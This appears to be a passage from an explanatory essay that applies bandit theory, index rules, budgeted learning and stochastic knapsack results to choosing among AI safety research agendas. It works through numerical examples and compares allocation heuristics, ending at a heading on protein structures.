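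This funder now chooses between the long shot with p = 0.2 and a reliable agenda that yields 0.65 per year. Never trying the long shot is worth 7.58, and trying it immediately is worth 7.88. The best plan, worth 7.91, is to back the reliable agenda for three years and then try the long shot. The funder learns nothing new about either agenda in those three years and switches only because it now expects to have more time. This could never be the best plan with a constant h. Weber points out that, in that case, nothing about an agenda changes while the funder collects a sure reward elsewhere, so there is no reason to return to it.

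The gain from waiting is less than half a per cent in this case, while the wrong order before the two-round deadline led to a loss of 40 per cent. The loss from using a constant rate depends mostly on whether the funder has slow projects that the real deadline could cut off.

### Computing the index of one agenda

Wang credits Gittins with the idea of letting the decision-maker abandon everything at any time for a fixed "retirement reward". This option allows the funder to study each agenda separately. In each state, the funder can only continue with the agenda or retire, and the index is the retirement reward at which the two choices are equally good.

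Suppose an agenda's first round yields no reward but has a 0.5 probability of showing that the approach is promising. If it does, the second round succeeds with probability 0.4, and success yields a reward of 1 in that round and every later one. The overall chance of success is again 0.2. Let g be 0.9, and let retirement yield λ per round, which is worth 10λ in total. The funder can work backwards from the second round.

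- If the approach is promising, continuing is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 10λ = 4 + 5.4λ.
- At the start, continuing is worth 0.9 × [0.5 × (4 + 5.4λ) + 0.5 × 10λ] = 1.8 + 6.93λ.
- Setting this equal to 10λ gives λ = 0.586, which is the index.

For agendas with more stages, a computer can find the index by trying values of λ. At λ = 0.5, continuing is worth 5.27 and retiring is worth 5, so the index is above 0.5. At λ = 0.6, continuing is worth 5.96 and retiring is worth 6, so the index is below 0.6. Repeatedly halving this interval gives the index to any desired accuracy.

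In this example, the agenda's starting index is 0.586 with a checkpoint after the first round. Without one, the funder would have to pay for both rounds before learning anything, and the index would be 0.511. A funder with a reliable alternative that yields 0.55 should therefore start this agenda only if there is a checkpoint. If the first round goes well, the index rises to 0.870.

The restart method gives the same answers without a retirement reward. It assumes the funder can exchange the agenda at any time for a copy in its original state. The index is (1 − g)V, where V is the value of the best plan with this option. For the long shot, each new copy has a 0.2 chance of being worth 10, and otherwise the funder starts again one round later. So V = 2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × V, which gives V = 7.14 and an index of 0.714.

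Both methods deal with one agenda at a time. According to Scully and Terenin, the fastest known algorithm for an agenda with finitely many states takes time that grows more slowly than the cube of the number of states. Agendas with infinitely many states are harder. The agenda with counts of successes and failures is one of these, because the counts can grow without limit, and researchers rely on approximations and bounds for it.

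### Weitzman's rule as a special case

Weber models Pandora's boxes as agendas of this kind. The first round on an agenda is a pilot that costs c and reveals the agenda's value v. Every later round yields (1 − g)v, which adds up to v after discounting if the funder continues forever. An agenda's value doesn't change after the pilot, so a funder that starts using the best agenda it has found will keep using it. Only that agenda's value counts in the end, even though rewards add up.

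Let s be the index as a lump sum, meaning the steady reward divided by 1 − g. For an agenda that the funder has not yet tried,

s = −c + g E[max(v, s)].

As g approaches 1, this becomes Weitzman's equation, E[max(v − s, 0)] = c. The discounted version shows what happens to agendas A, B and C when time is short and each pilot takes a round.

| Discount factor g | Index of A | Index of B | Index of C | Order |
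|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 30 | C, A, B |
| 0.9 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 13.7 | C, A, B |
| 0.7 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 4.9 | C, A, B |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 0.9 | B, A, C |

C stays first even when each round carries a 30 per cent risk of being too late. When the risk is 60 per cent, the funder can't count on having time for a second pilot, and the order is the same as ranking by expected value minus cost.

Scully and Terenin also apply the index to research that needs two pilots, a cheap one that roughly indicates an agenda's value and a more expensive one that reveals it fully. The funder solves Weitzman's equation for each possible result of the first pilot, and then a similar equation for the first pilot. The resulting rule is optimal, as Weitzman had suspected.

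### Beyond the classical setting

Wang relaxes the independence requirement by letting agendas depend on a shared history, so long as they are independent of one another once the funder knows that history. Suppose the usefulness of several agendas depends on which kind of AI system developers have adopted. If the funder knows which kind it is, and each agenda's results reveal nothing further about the others, backing the agenda with the highest index is still optimal. The condition fails if the funder doesn't know and one agenda's results would help it find out, because the funder could then learn about the other agendas from those results.

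A 1997 continuous-time version of this result established that one particular plan was optimal. Wang proves, for separate rounds, that this plan follows the index and that every plan that does so is optimal. The result also allows an agenda's rewards to depend on its whole past rather than only its current state. The proof replaces each agenda's rewards with a sequence that never rises, built from the lowest index so far, and shows that the value of the best plan is unchanged. This sequence is made up of the prevailing charges in Weber's argument.

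Scully and Terenin describe several other problems in which the index is still optimal. In one, backing a project can produce new projects, as when a successful interpretability method opens three new lines of work. The index must then include the value of these descendants, and existing proofs cover only some versions of the problem. The index is also optimal when new projects arrive from outside at random and at a steady rate, but the theorem doesn't hold if they can arrive in an arbitrary pattern.

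A funder that needs only one working solution can also use the index to minimise the expected time until the first success. For each agenda, the funder considers every possible cut-off date and divides the expected time spent by the chance of finishing by the cut-off. It then backs the agenda with the lowest ratio. Suppose one agenda is equally likely to take one year or nine, and another will take exactly four. The first takes longer on average, at five years, but it has an even chance of finishing within one year, so its ratio is 2, compared with 4 for the second. The funder should try the first agenda for a year and switch to the second if it hasn't finished. The expected wait is three years, a year less than if the funder had backed the second agenda from the start.

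When the agendas are correlated in more complicated ways, the index becomes a heuristic. Scully and Terenin's main example is Bayesian optimisation, which engineers use to tune machine-learning systems when each test is expensive. Each possible setting is like a closed box, but testing one setting also reveals something about similar ones. A funder could similarly update its beliefs about every agenda after each result and then recompute all the indices. The new indices would reflect what past results revealed about other agendas, but the value assigned to a test would not include what it might reveal about other agendas in future. Even so, the index rule matched or beat most competing methods on the standard benchmarks that Scully and Terenin report.

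## Fixed budgets, several grants at once and agendas that change while unfunded

Weitzman's rule and the Gittins index both assume that the funder can always pay for another round of work, which isn't true under a hard budget. Suppose the funder choosing among A, B and C has a hard budget of two pilots and, as in the original example, must pay for an agenda's pilot before using that agenda. Since unspent money is worthless, the funder can ignore costs and compare plans by the average value of the agenda it ends up with.

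Weitzman's rule starts with C and, if C fails, moves to A. C is worth 40 one time in ten, and otherwise A is worth 10 half the time, so the average is

0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 8.5.

A funder that chooses two pilots in advance can do better. B and C together have an expected value of 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.4, because the funder still gets B's certain 6 if C fails. A and B together have an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8.

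The best plan starts with A. If A is worth 10, B can't improve on it, so the funder spends its second pilot on C and gets 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 10 = 13 on average. If A is worth nothing, B's 6 is better than C's average of 4. The plan is worth

0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 6 = 9.5.

Starting with B or C leads to 9.4 at best. So the funder should choose B if it can afford one pilot, start with A if it can afford two, and start with C if it has no cap and can keep what it saves. A ranks second by both expected value and reservation value, but it should go first when the budget covers two pilots because its result determines which of the other pilots is worth more.

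No index can reproduce this plan. After A's pilot, B and C are in the same states whether A succeeded or failed, and the funder can pay for one more pilot either way. An index would therefore rank B and C the same way in both cases, but the best plan is to pilot C if A succeeded and B if A failed.

Most of the loss comes from the cap of two pilots rather than from the rule that unspent money lapses. If the funder could keep unspent money but still pay for only two pilots, trying C and then B would be worth 7.5 after costs, because a success with C would save the cost of the second pilot. The plan that starts with A would also be worth 7.5, and Weitzman's order would be worth 6.6.

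### Learning with a fixed number of experiments

Computer scientists study a closely related problem called budgeted learning. The funder may run at most h experiments, divided among the agendas however it likes, and then backs the agenda with the highest expected value. Unlike in the example above, it may back an agenda it has never tested. With two experiments, it would therefore test C and A and keep B as a fallback. This plan has an expected value of 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6) = 11.2.

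*The Ratio Index for Budgeted Learning, with Applications* (Goel, Khanna and Null, 2013) proves that budgeted learning has no exact index either. Suppose one agenda has a record of 5 successes and 4 failures, another has 28 and 19, and the funder can run one more experiment before choosing between them. Testing the agenda with the shorter record gives an expected success rate of 0.598 for the final choice. Testing the other gives 0.596, because the funder would still choose it even if the test failed. If there is also a third agenda with a record of 28 and 19, testing one of the two agendas with longer records becomes the better choice, at 0.601, because the funder can switch to the other if the test fails. The third agenda therefore reverses the order in which the first two should be ranked, but an index can't reflect this because it scores each agenda only on its own record.

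Goel and colleagues then look for an index that is good enough. Take one agenda and any plan for it, which may test the agenda, adopt it or abandon it. The plan's cost is the expected number of experiments divided by h, plus the probability of adopting the agenda. The ratio index is the highest expected value per unit of cost that any plan achieves. An agenda worth R with probability p and otherwise nothing, whose value one test reveals, has the index

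pR / min(1, p + 1/h).

The funder can adopt such an agenda untested, at a cost of 1, or test it and adopt it only if it succeeds, at a cost of p + 1/h.

| Experiments allowed (h) | Ratio index of A | Ratio index of B | Ratio index of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 6 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6 | 20 |

When the budget covers only one experiment, the order is the same as ranking by expected value. As h grows, each experiment uses a smaller share of the budget, and the order becomes that of the reservation values.

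For agendas with more stages, a computer can calculate the index by working backwards from the last states. For each state, it finds the highest value the funder can get at each cost. Plotted against cost, these values form a curve of straight segments that never get steeper, and the slope of the first segment is the index. The funder needs to compute the table of indices only once, because the rule uses the original h even after some of the experiments are gone.

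The rule is to test the agenda with the highest index until the experiments run out, and then adopt the agenda with the highest expected value. Goel and colleagues prove that this secures at least 22 per cent of the best plan's value. Any plan costs at most 2 units, one for experiments and one for the final adoption. If the best plan's value is p* and the rule has so far secured p, some agenda must still offer at least (p* − p)/2 per unit of cost. The chance that experiments remain after the rule has incurred a cost of c is at least 1 − c. Adding up the gains from c = 0 to c = 1 gives a share of 1 − e^(−1/4), or about 0.22.

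The rule does much better than that for A, B and C. With two experiments, a funder following the rule tests C and then, if C fails, wastes the second experiment on B, whose value the funder already knows. The rule still gets 9.4 out of a possible 11.2.

A funder can also use the Gittins index, with a discount factor of 1 − 1/h. Goel and colleagues show that this guarantees a constant share of the best plan's value. The guarantee is weak because the Gittins index can be anywhere from a quarter of the ratio index to 18 times it, but they cite earlier studies in which such rules often worked well. With h = 2, the discount factor is 0.5. If each agenda's expected value counts as its reward per round, the Gittins indices are 7.3 for C, 6.7 for A and 6 for B, so the funder tests C and A and gets the full 11.2.

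The same approach helps with deadlines, where the ordinary Gittins rule can fail. If h rounds remain, the funder can use an index to experiment for the first half, then spend the second half on whichever agenda looks best. A funder that doesn't know its deadline can repeat this in phases of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and still get a constant share of the best possible total reward whenever the deadline arrives. These guarantees assume that new results leave an agenda's expected reward unchanged on average. They don't cover a slow project that is certain to produce nothing this year and a lot next year.

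### When the cost is uncertain

So far the funder has known what each piece of work will cost, but research projects can overrun. In the stochastic knapsack problem, each project has a known value but an uncertain cost, which the funder learns only by carrying the project out. The funder gains the value of each completed project until one exceeds the remaining budget. That project adds no value, and the programme ends. Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008), in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, measure how much the funder gains by choosing each project in light of the costs so far. Their measure, the adaptivity gap, is the largest possible ratio of the best adaptive plan's expected value to that of the best fixed order.

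In one of their examples, here with a budget of $10 million, three projects have equal value.

| Project | Cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million or $6 million, with equal probability |
| 2 | $8 million |
| 3 | $4 million or $9 million, with equal probability |

The best fixed order is 1, 2, 3. Project 2 fits only if project 1 costs $2 million, so the funder completes 1.5 projects on average. An adaptive funder also starts with project 1 and continues with project 2 if $8 million is left. If only $4 million is left, it tries project 3 instead, which fits half the time. This raises the average to 1.75 projects, which is 7/6 of the fixed order's average.

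Dean and colleagues prove that a well-chosen fixed order always achieves at least a quarter of what the best adaptive plan would, so the ratio of adaptive to fixed is at most 4. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, show that the ratio can be as high as 1.37, in which case the fixed order loses about 27 per cent. The worst-case ratio is therefore between 1.37 and 4.

Adaptivity can be more valuable when an overrun destroys everything, as it might if a programme had to close without publishing. For this version, Barak and Talgam-Cohen put the largest ratio between 2 and 8.47. They also find that a single look at the accounts partway through, similar to an interim review, can improve on the best fixed plan by up to 69 per cent. Some risk of an overrun can be worth taking. In one of their examples, with many small projects that each have a tiny chance of using up the whole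 budget, the best plan has a 37 per cent chance of losing everything.

An exact index exists in one special case. Dean and colleagues note that if costs follow exponential distributions, it is optimal to fund projects in order of value divided by expected cost. *Stochastic Knapsack with Costs* (Barak, Berlin and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which each job takes an uncertain amount of time and also has a cost. This version would suit a funder that has a firm deadline but can use saved money elsewhere.

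The factor of 4 assumes that the funder can't cancel a project once it has started. Suppose there are 100 projects, each equally likely to cost nothing or slightly more than the whole budget. A funder that must see each project through completes about one before an overrun ends the programme. If it could cancel a project as soon as it started to spend money, it would complete about 50. Paying in instalments, which lets the funder cancel, can therefore be worth far more than choosing a good order.

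The model is also limited to learning about costs. A completed project contributes its value whatever the funder later learns, so Dean and colleagues can replace an uncertain value with its average. When the funder keeps only the best agenda, as with A, B and C, learning about values is the reason to adapt, so their bound doesn't apply.

### More than one scarce resource

Money is often not the only limit. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) considers a learner that has a separate budget for each of several resources and must stop when any of them runs out. The learner starts with no beliefs about the options. Each time it tries one, it sees a reward and the amount of each resource used, both drawn from a fixed distribution.

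Suppose that each interpretability grant uses one unit of computing capacity, each evaluations grant uses one unit of specialist reviewers' time, and each grant produces a result worth 1. With 100 units of each resource, a funder that backs only one agenda gets results worth 100, while one that alternates gets 200. With d agendas that each depend on a different resource, alternating produces d times as much value as backing one. Even a fully informed funder therefore needs to fund a mixture, whereas in an ordinary bandit problem with fixed but unknown odds, a gambler who learned the odds would play the best machine every time.

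One of the algorithms that Badanidiyuru and colleagues propose sets a price for each resource and adjusts these prices as the budgets run down. In each round it makes optimistic estimates of each option's reward and resource use, then chooses the option with the most reward for the price of those resources. Because the prices coordinate the options, a funder that knows them can again score each agenda separately.

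With m agendas and a smallest budget of B units, the algorithm falls short of the best possible total by a share roughly proportional to √(m/B), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 10 agendas, √(m/B) is 0.1 for 1,000 grants but 0.5 for 40 grants. Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Their applications include online advertising and pricing, where the learner makes many small decisions, but the guarantee is of little use to a safety funder that makes a few dozen grants. Goel and colleagues similarly point out that guarantees of this type are uninformative when there are more options than trials, and recommend starting from explicit prior beliefs in such cases.

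### Several agendas at once, and minimum grants

The Gittins theorem applies to a funder that backs one agenda per round, but most funders back several. Extending the rule to back as many of the highest-index agendas as the budget allows is not always optimal, even when the theorem's other conditions hold.

Suppose agenda X delivers 10 after two rounds of funding, and two other agendas, Y and Z, each deliver 6 after one round. The funder can back two agendas at once and has no deadline, and g is 0.9. The index is 6 for Y and Z and 4.7 for X. A funder that follows the index backs Y and Z first and then X alone for two rounds, which is worth 12 + 0.81 × 10 = 20.1. If it instead backs X and Y first and then X and Z, it gets 6 + 0.9 × (10 + 6) = 20.4. Leaving X until last is worse because half the funding capacity goes unused during the two rounds X needs. A longer list of agendas would reduce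 the loss, because the funder could back another agenda alongside X.

Minimum grant sizes waste capacity in a similar way. Suppose a funder has $10 million. One project costs $6 million and is worth 9, and two others cost $5 million each and are worth 7 each. The first offers the most value per dollar, but funding it leaves $4 million, which is too little for either of the others. The funder gets 9, whereas funding the other two would have produced 14. If partial grants were possible and produced proportionate results, the funder could support the first project and four fifths of another, for a total of 14.6.

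If a funder knows the value and cost of each grant, choosing grants in order of value per dollar falls short of the best possible selection by at most the value of the first grant that doesn't fit the budget. This shortfall can be a large share of the total value for a funder that makes three grants a year, but it hardly matters for one that makes three hundred.

### Moving researchers between agendas

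The index theorems also assume that switching between agendas costs nothing. A funder can redirect money quickly, but it then needs people who are able and willing to do the new work. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much money it takes to change what scientists study. It used data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, which sometimes sets aside about $2–3 million for a competition on a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. Myers examined how scientists' decisions to apply depended on the money offered and how close the topic was to their earlier work, and inferred how much money compensates for a given change of direction.

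His own summary for general readers, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), estimates that changing a scientist's research by 30 per cent takes roughly $4 million in expected funding. Changes of that size are common in the data, but $4 million is far more than any of the NIH's usual grants. An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), instead reported that a qualitatively small change, of one standard deviation, required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The similarity of the topic also matters much more than the amount on offer, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

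The scientist spends the grant on research, so the $4 million is not a pure loss. Myers also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost. But the change of topic may not last. Compared with applicants of equal quality who missed out because of unrelated budget limits, winners published more and moved closer to the competition's topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. These figures come from biomedicine, where scientists train for many years in a specialty. AI safety researchers might switch topics for less money, but Myers's data can't show whether they do.

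The earlier example, with a long shot that has a 0.2 chance of success and a reliable agenda that yields 0.5 per year, shows how switching costs affect an index. With free switching and g = 0.9, trying the long shot first was worth 5.6, compared with 5 for the reliable agenda alone. Now suppose there is only one research team, and moving it between agendas costs k.

If the team works on the reliable agenda, trying the long shot costs k now and, four times in five, another k a year later. The plan is worth 5.6 − 1.72k, which is more than 5 only if k is below 0.35, or about eight months of the reliable agenda's output. If the team is already working on the long shot, it should complete the first year whatever k is, because 5.6 − 0.72k is always more than 5 − k. So at k = 0.5 the funder should leave the team on whichever agenda it is already working on, even though the funder knows the same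 things about the two agendas in both cases.

An index that reflects only this knowledge can't give both answers. The funder could include the presence of a team in an agenda's state, but the state would then change when the team left to work on something else, and the Gittins theorem requires an unfunded agenda's state to stay the same.

### Agendas that change while unfunded

An agenda rarely stays the same while it is unfunded. Tham (2020) studied laboratories whose NIH grants lapsed temporarily because renewal was delayed. Over the two years around a delay, an interrupted laboratory spent over 20 per cent less in an average month and over 90 per cent less at the lowest point. Most of the drop was in staff pay. A funder that returns to an agenda after such a gap may find that the team has gone. Other agendas advance without the funder because someone else pays for the work or better tools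 make it easier.

Mathematicians call such agendas restless, and Peter Whittle proposed an index for them in the late 1980s, defined for each agenda separately. In each round, the funder either backs the agenda or leaves it idle and receives a subsidy λ. The agenda may change state either way. The funder always backs the agenda if the subsidy is very low and never does if it is very high. The Whittle index of a state is the subsidy at which the two choices are equally good.

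The subsidy represents what the money could earn elsewhere. Niño-Mora (2023), in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, explains how it arises when a funder has N agendas and can back exactly M of them per round. Whittle relaxed this requirement so that the funder only has to back M on average. The relaxed problem still allows every plan that the original does, so its best value is an upper limit on what the funder can achieve in the original. It also splits into N separate problems. Given a price for backing an agenda, the funder can decide on each one separately by asking whether backing it is worth that price. *Threshold-indexability of restless bandits with real interval state spaces* (2026) describes the Whittle index as a critical price, below which the funder should back the agenda and above which it should not.

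When the budget covers M agendas per round, Whittle's rule is to fund the M with the highest Whittle indices. If an agenda doesn't change while unfunded, its Whittle index is its Gittins index. Niño-Mora reports an extension to projects that can run at several activity levels, which would allow for grants of different sizes.

Suppose an agenda yields 0.5 per year now and 1 per year once it matures, and that it has a 0.2 chance of maturing in any year when the funder backs it. Let u be its chance of maturing in a year when the funder doesn't. With g = 0.9, a mature agenda is worth 10. If V is the value of the immature agenda to a funder that keeps backing it, then

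V = 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8V),

which gives V = 8.21. Leaving the agenda idle for a year is worth λ + 0.9 × (10u + (1 − u)V). The two are equal when λ is about 0.82 − 1.61u, which is the index.

| Chance u of maturing while unfunded | Whittle index |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |

If the agenda matures only with the funder's help, its index is the Gittins index of 0.82. If it matures just as quickly without the funder, its index is this year's yield of 0.5, because early support doesn't speed it up. A funder with a reliable alternative worth 0.6 per year should back the immature agenda in the first case. In the second, it should fund the alternative until others have done the early work, then switch to the agenda.

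The Whittle index exists only if raising the subsidy for idling never turns a state in which idling was best into one in which funding is best, a condition called indexability. Suppose a shared research tool needs either a year of maintenance now, which produces no findings, or a two-year rebuild starting next year, which yields 0.25 per year in new findings. After either option, the tool needs nothing more. At a subsidy of zero, waiting for the rebuild is better. At a subsidy of 1, maintenance now is worth 9 and waiting is worth 8.7, because the rebuild would take up two years in which the funder could have collected the subsidy. Raising the subsidy has switched the best choice this year from idling to funding, so this agenda has no Whittle index.

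Whittle knew of no simple test for indexability. Niño-Mora and others have since found sufficient conditions for it, and algorithms that check whether an agenda with finitely many states is indexable and, if so, compute its index. Other priority rules don't require indexability, and *Asymptotically optimal priority policies for indexable and nonindexable restless bandits* (2016) proves that some of them are close to optimal when there are many projects.

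Even when the index exists, following it is usually not optimal. Whittle conjectured that the loss per project would disappear as the numbers of projects and places grew in a fixed proportion. Richard Weber and Gideon Weiss showed that this is true for identical projects if following the rule always leads to the same stable mix of project states. They also found counterexamples where the mix doesn't settle and the conjecture fails. When the mix settles and some further technical conditions hold, the loss shrinks exponentially as the number of projects grows, according to *Model Predictive Control is almost Optimal for Heterogeneous Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2025).

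The rule has also done well in simulations. Niño-Mora and Pellitero García (2026), in *A belief-state restless bandit model for treatment adherence*, modelled a health service that can support only some of the patients who might stop taking their treatment. Whittle's rule and a closely related rule performed best in their large-scale experiments, and choosing the patients with the greatest immediate benefit could do much worse when capacity was tight. *Indexability of Restless Bandit Problems and Optimality of Whittle's Index* (2008) studied a communications problem in which a user can check only some of the available channels. It found that Whittle's rule was nearly optimal and that choosing the channels with the greatest immediate benefit did much worse.

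A funder with a handful of agendas can't rely on these results, as an example with decay shows. Suppose a team yields 0.7 per year while funded but breaks up permanently after one unfunded year. Its Whittle index is 0.7. The only other agenda is the long shot, with an index of 0.714, so a funder following Whittle's rule tries the long shot first. It fails four times in five, and by then the team has broken up, so this plan is worth 2, compared with 7 for staying with the team.

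The index is wrong here because it assumes the funder can always earn about 0.7 elsewhere. If the funder also had a reliable agenda that yielded 0.7 and didn't decay, trying the long shot first would be worth 7.04, slightly more than staying with the team.

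## Heuristic rules and how they perform

No index rule is guaranteed to be optimal for a funder with a few agendas, a budget that lapses and teams that disperse without funding, so the funder has to use a heuristic. The common heuristics differ in how much information they need and in whether they count what the funder would learn from an agenda as part of its value.

In the example with A, B and C and a hard budget of two pilots, the best plan is worth 9.5 on average, and Weitzman's order is worth 8.5.

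### Rules that rely on current estimates

The simplest rule is to give every agenda an equal share. The funder needs only a budget and a list of agendas, so bad estimates do no harm, but a hopeless agenda gets as much as the best one. The shares also depend on how the funder draws up the list. With ten agendas, splitting one in two raises its share from 10 to 18 per cent. Equal shares can also be too small to pay for anything. In the two-pilot example, each agenda would get two thirds of the cost of a pilot, and the funder would learn nothing if a pilot has to be finished to give results.

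Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with a given sum, often score problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. In its quantitative form, the score is a product of three ratios:

value per extra dollar = (value / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / % increase in funding) × (% increase in funding / extra dollar)

The first ratio measures importance, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. Suppose solving problem X is worth 1,000 and X receives $20 million a year, while solving problem Y is worth 200 and Y receives $2 million. For both, 10 per cent more funding would solve 1 per cent of the problem. An extra $1 million raises X's funding by 5 per cent, which solves 0.5 per cent of the problem and is worth 5. The same sum raises Y's funding by 50 per cent, which solves 5 per cent of the problem and is worth 10, so Y ranks first even though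 X is five times as important.

The most common mistake is to estimate the three factors as if they were unrelated. For example, Y may have little funding because researchers tried it and gave up. If 10 per cent more funding would solve only 0.4 per cent of Y, an extra million spent on Y is worth 4, and X ranks first. The score also describes a whole problem rather than the next grant, and it leaves out the value of the information that grant would produce.

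For A, B and C, whose pilots all cost the same, an accurate score of this kind would give the same order as stand-alone expected value. A funder using that ranking estimates what each agenda is worth by itself and funds them from the top down until the money runs out. It chooses B and then A, which together are worth 8.0, less than any other pair. The ranking counts A's expected value of 5 in full, but a funder that already has B's 6 gains only 4 more from A, and only half the time.

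Greedy choice by marginal value corrects this. Before each grant, the funder works out how much every remaining agenda would add to those already funded. The funder again chooses B first. A would then add 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2 and C would add 0.1 × (40 − 6) = 3.4, so the funder chooses C, for a total value of 9.4.

This rule needs better information than a ranking does, because the funder must estimate how agendas overlap. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports AI safety work, asks its advisers for estimates of marginal value. Greedy choice has a proven guarantee when each agenda adds less the more agendas the funder has already chosen, but it can fail when agendas are valuable only together, since the first adds nothing alone. It also counts only the value of the next grant, so it leaves out A's value in showing which pilot to run next, though here that lowers the result by only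 0.1.

### Rules that pay for learning

Bandit researchers use "greedy" in a narrower sense, for a rule that always chooses the option with the highest estimated reward. A funder following this rule never funds an agenda just to learn about it, so one or two unlucky early projects can lead the funder to abandon a good agenda permanently. Under three well-known rules, the funder avoids this by spending some money on options that look worse.

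Under explore-then-commit, the funder chooses a number m in advance, gives every agenda m grants, and then puts all the remaining money into the one with the best average result. Suppose it will make 40 grants and has two agendas, whose projects succeed 60 and 40 per cent of the time, but it doesn't know which is which.

| Grants to each agenda before committing | Chance of committing to the better agenda | Expected successes |
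|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20.8 |
| 3 | 68% | 21.2 |
| 6 | 75% | 21.4 |
| 10 | 81% | 21.3 |
| 20 (equal shares) | no grants left | 20.0 |

A funder that knew the better agenda from the start would expect 24 successes. Even with the best m, explore-then-commit achieves about a third of the possible improvement over equal shares. With 400 grants, trying each agenda 30 times would give about 230 successes out of a possible 240, or three quarters of the improvement. A funder that commits too early may choose the worse agenda and never find out, but waiting too long leaves little money to spend on the better one.

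Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules have no point of commitment. In the version called UCB1, which *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) sets out, the funder tries every agenda once and then always backs the one with the highest value of

average result + √(2 ln t / n)

where n is the number of grants the agenda has received, t is the number of grants to all agendas, and results range from 0 to 1. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which halves each time the agenda's number of grants quadruples, if t stays the same. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985 and explains the sum as a level that the agenda's true average is unlikely to exceed. The funder therefore judges each agenda by how good it could plausibly be. If the agenda turns out to be bad, further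 results bring its score down.

Suppose a funder has made 20 grants. Agenda D received 16, of which 10 succeeded, and agenda E received 4, of which 1 succeeded. Adding each agenda's bonus to its success rate gives D a score of 0.625 + 0.612 = 1.24 and E a score of 0.25 + 1.224 = 1.47, so the next grant goes to E. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), which compares language models with standard bandit rules, uses a smaller bonus of √(1/n), where n is the number of grants the agenda has received, because earlier experiments found it worked well. With that bonus D scores 0.875 and E scores 0.75, so the next grant goes to D. With only a few dozen grants, the choice of bonus can affect the decision as much as the grants' results do.

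UCB is an index rule because the funder scores each agenda using only that agenda's own record and the total number of grants, which is shared by all agendas. The index is not optimal, but it has a guarantee on its shortfall, the difference between the total reward from always backing the best option and the rule's own total. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) reports that under UCB1 this shortfall grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, which matches the best possible growth up to a constant factor. The constant makes little difference over millions of rounds, but it may account for most of the shortfall over forty. UCB's advantage over the Gittins index is that it requires neither a discount factor nor prior probabilities.

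Thompson sampling requires prior probabilities. The funder assigns a probability to each possible value of each agenda, randomly draws one value for each agenda from those probabilities, and backs the agenda with the highest draw. It then updates its probabilities and draws again. The chance that it backs an agenda therefore equals the probability it currently gives to that agenda being the best. Thompson proposed the method in 1933, and *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025) calls it the first bandit algorithm. Its guarantees are generally slightly weaker than UCB's, but it often does better in practice. It is also much easier to compute than the Gittins index, according to *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017).

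A funder using Thompson sampling on the two-pilot example would start with A 45 per cent of the time, B 45 per cent and C 10 per cent. If it draws again among the two untried agendas, it ends up with A and B in 81 per cent of cases and averages about 8.2. It seldom tries C because C is unlikely to be the best agenda, even though C would add the most to B. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* mentions two alternatives, the knowledge gradient and information-directed sampling, which are designed to estimate the value of each trial's information more carefully.

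### Drawing lots above a quality bar

A funder that doubts its own rankings can judge each proposal as pass or fail to exclude weak ones, then draw lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council introduced such a lottery in 2013, and *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* also lists the Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" grants among the schemes that use random allocation.

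One argument for lotteries is that panels already decide many cases by chance. *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?* (Sakamoto, 2023) describes a test of this by Graves and colleagues, who resampled reviewers' scores for Australian medical research proposals to create 1,000 hypothetical panel judgements for each proposal. Of 620 proposals that had won funding, only 255 won it in all 1,000 judgements. Sakamoto also cites a survey in which applicants spent as long on their proposals under a lottery as before, although supporters expect lotteries to save applicants work. The drawback of a lottery is that the funder ignores whatever its reviewers know about the proposals that qualify for the draw.

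In the two-pilot example, drawing two of the three agendas at random is worth 8.6 on average, more than ranking them by expected value. The random draw does well because all three agendas are worth having. Adding a worthless fourth agenda would lower the average to 6.8, so it matters a good deal which agendas are allowed into the draw.

| Rule | Pilots | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone expected value | B and A | 8.0 |
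| Thompson sampling among untried agendas | usually A and B | 8.2 |
| Weitzman's order | C, then A if C fails | 8.5 |
| Lottery | any two, equally likely | 8.6 |
| Greedy marginal value | B, then C | 9.4 |
| Best plan | A, then C if A succeeds or B if it fails | 9.5 |

UCB1 and explore-then-commit are missing from the table because both start by trying every agenda once, and the funder can't afford three pilots. Those rules and Thompson sampling are also designed for repeated trials, which the example doesn't have. Testing how well they handle repeated trials requires a setting with many more decisions.

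### A million trials on protein structures

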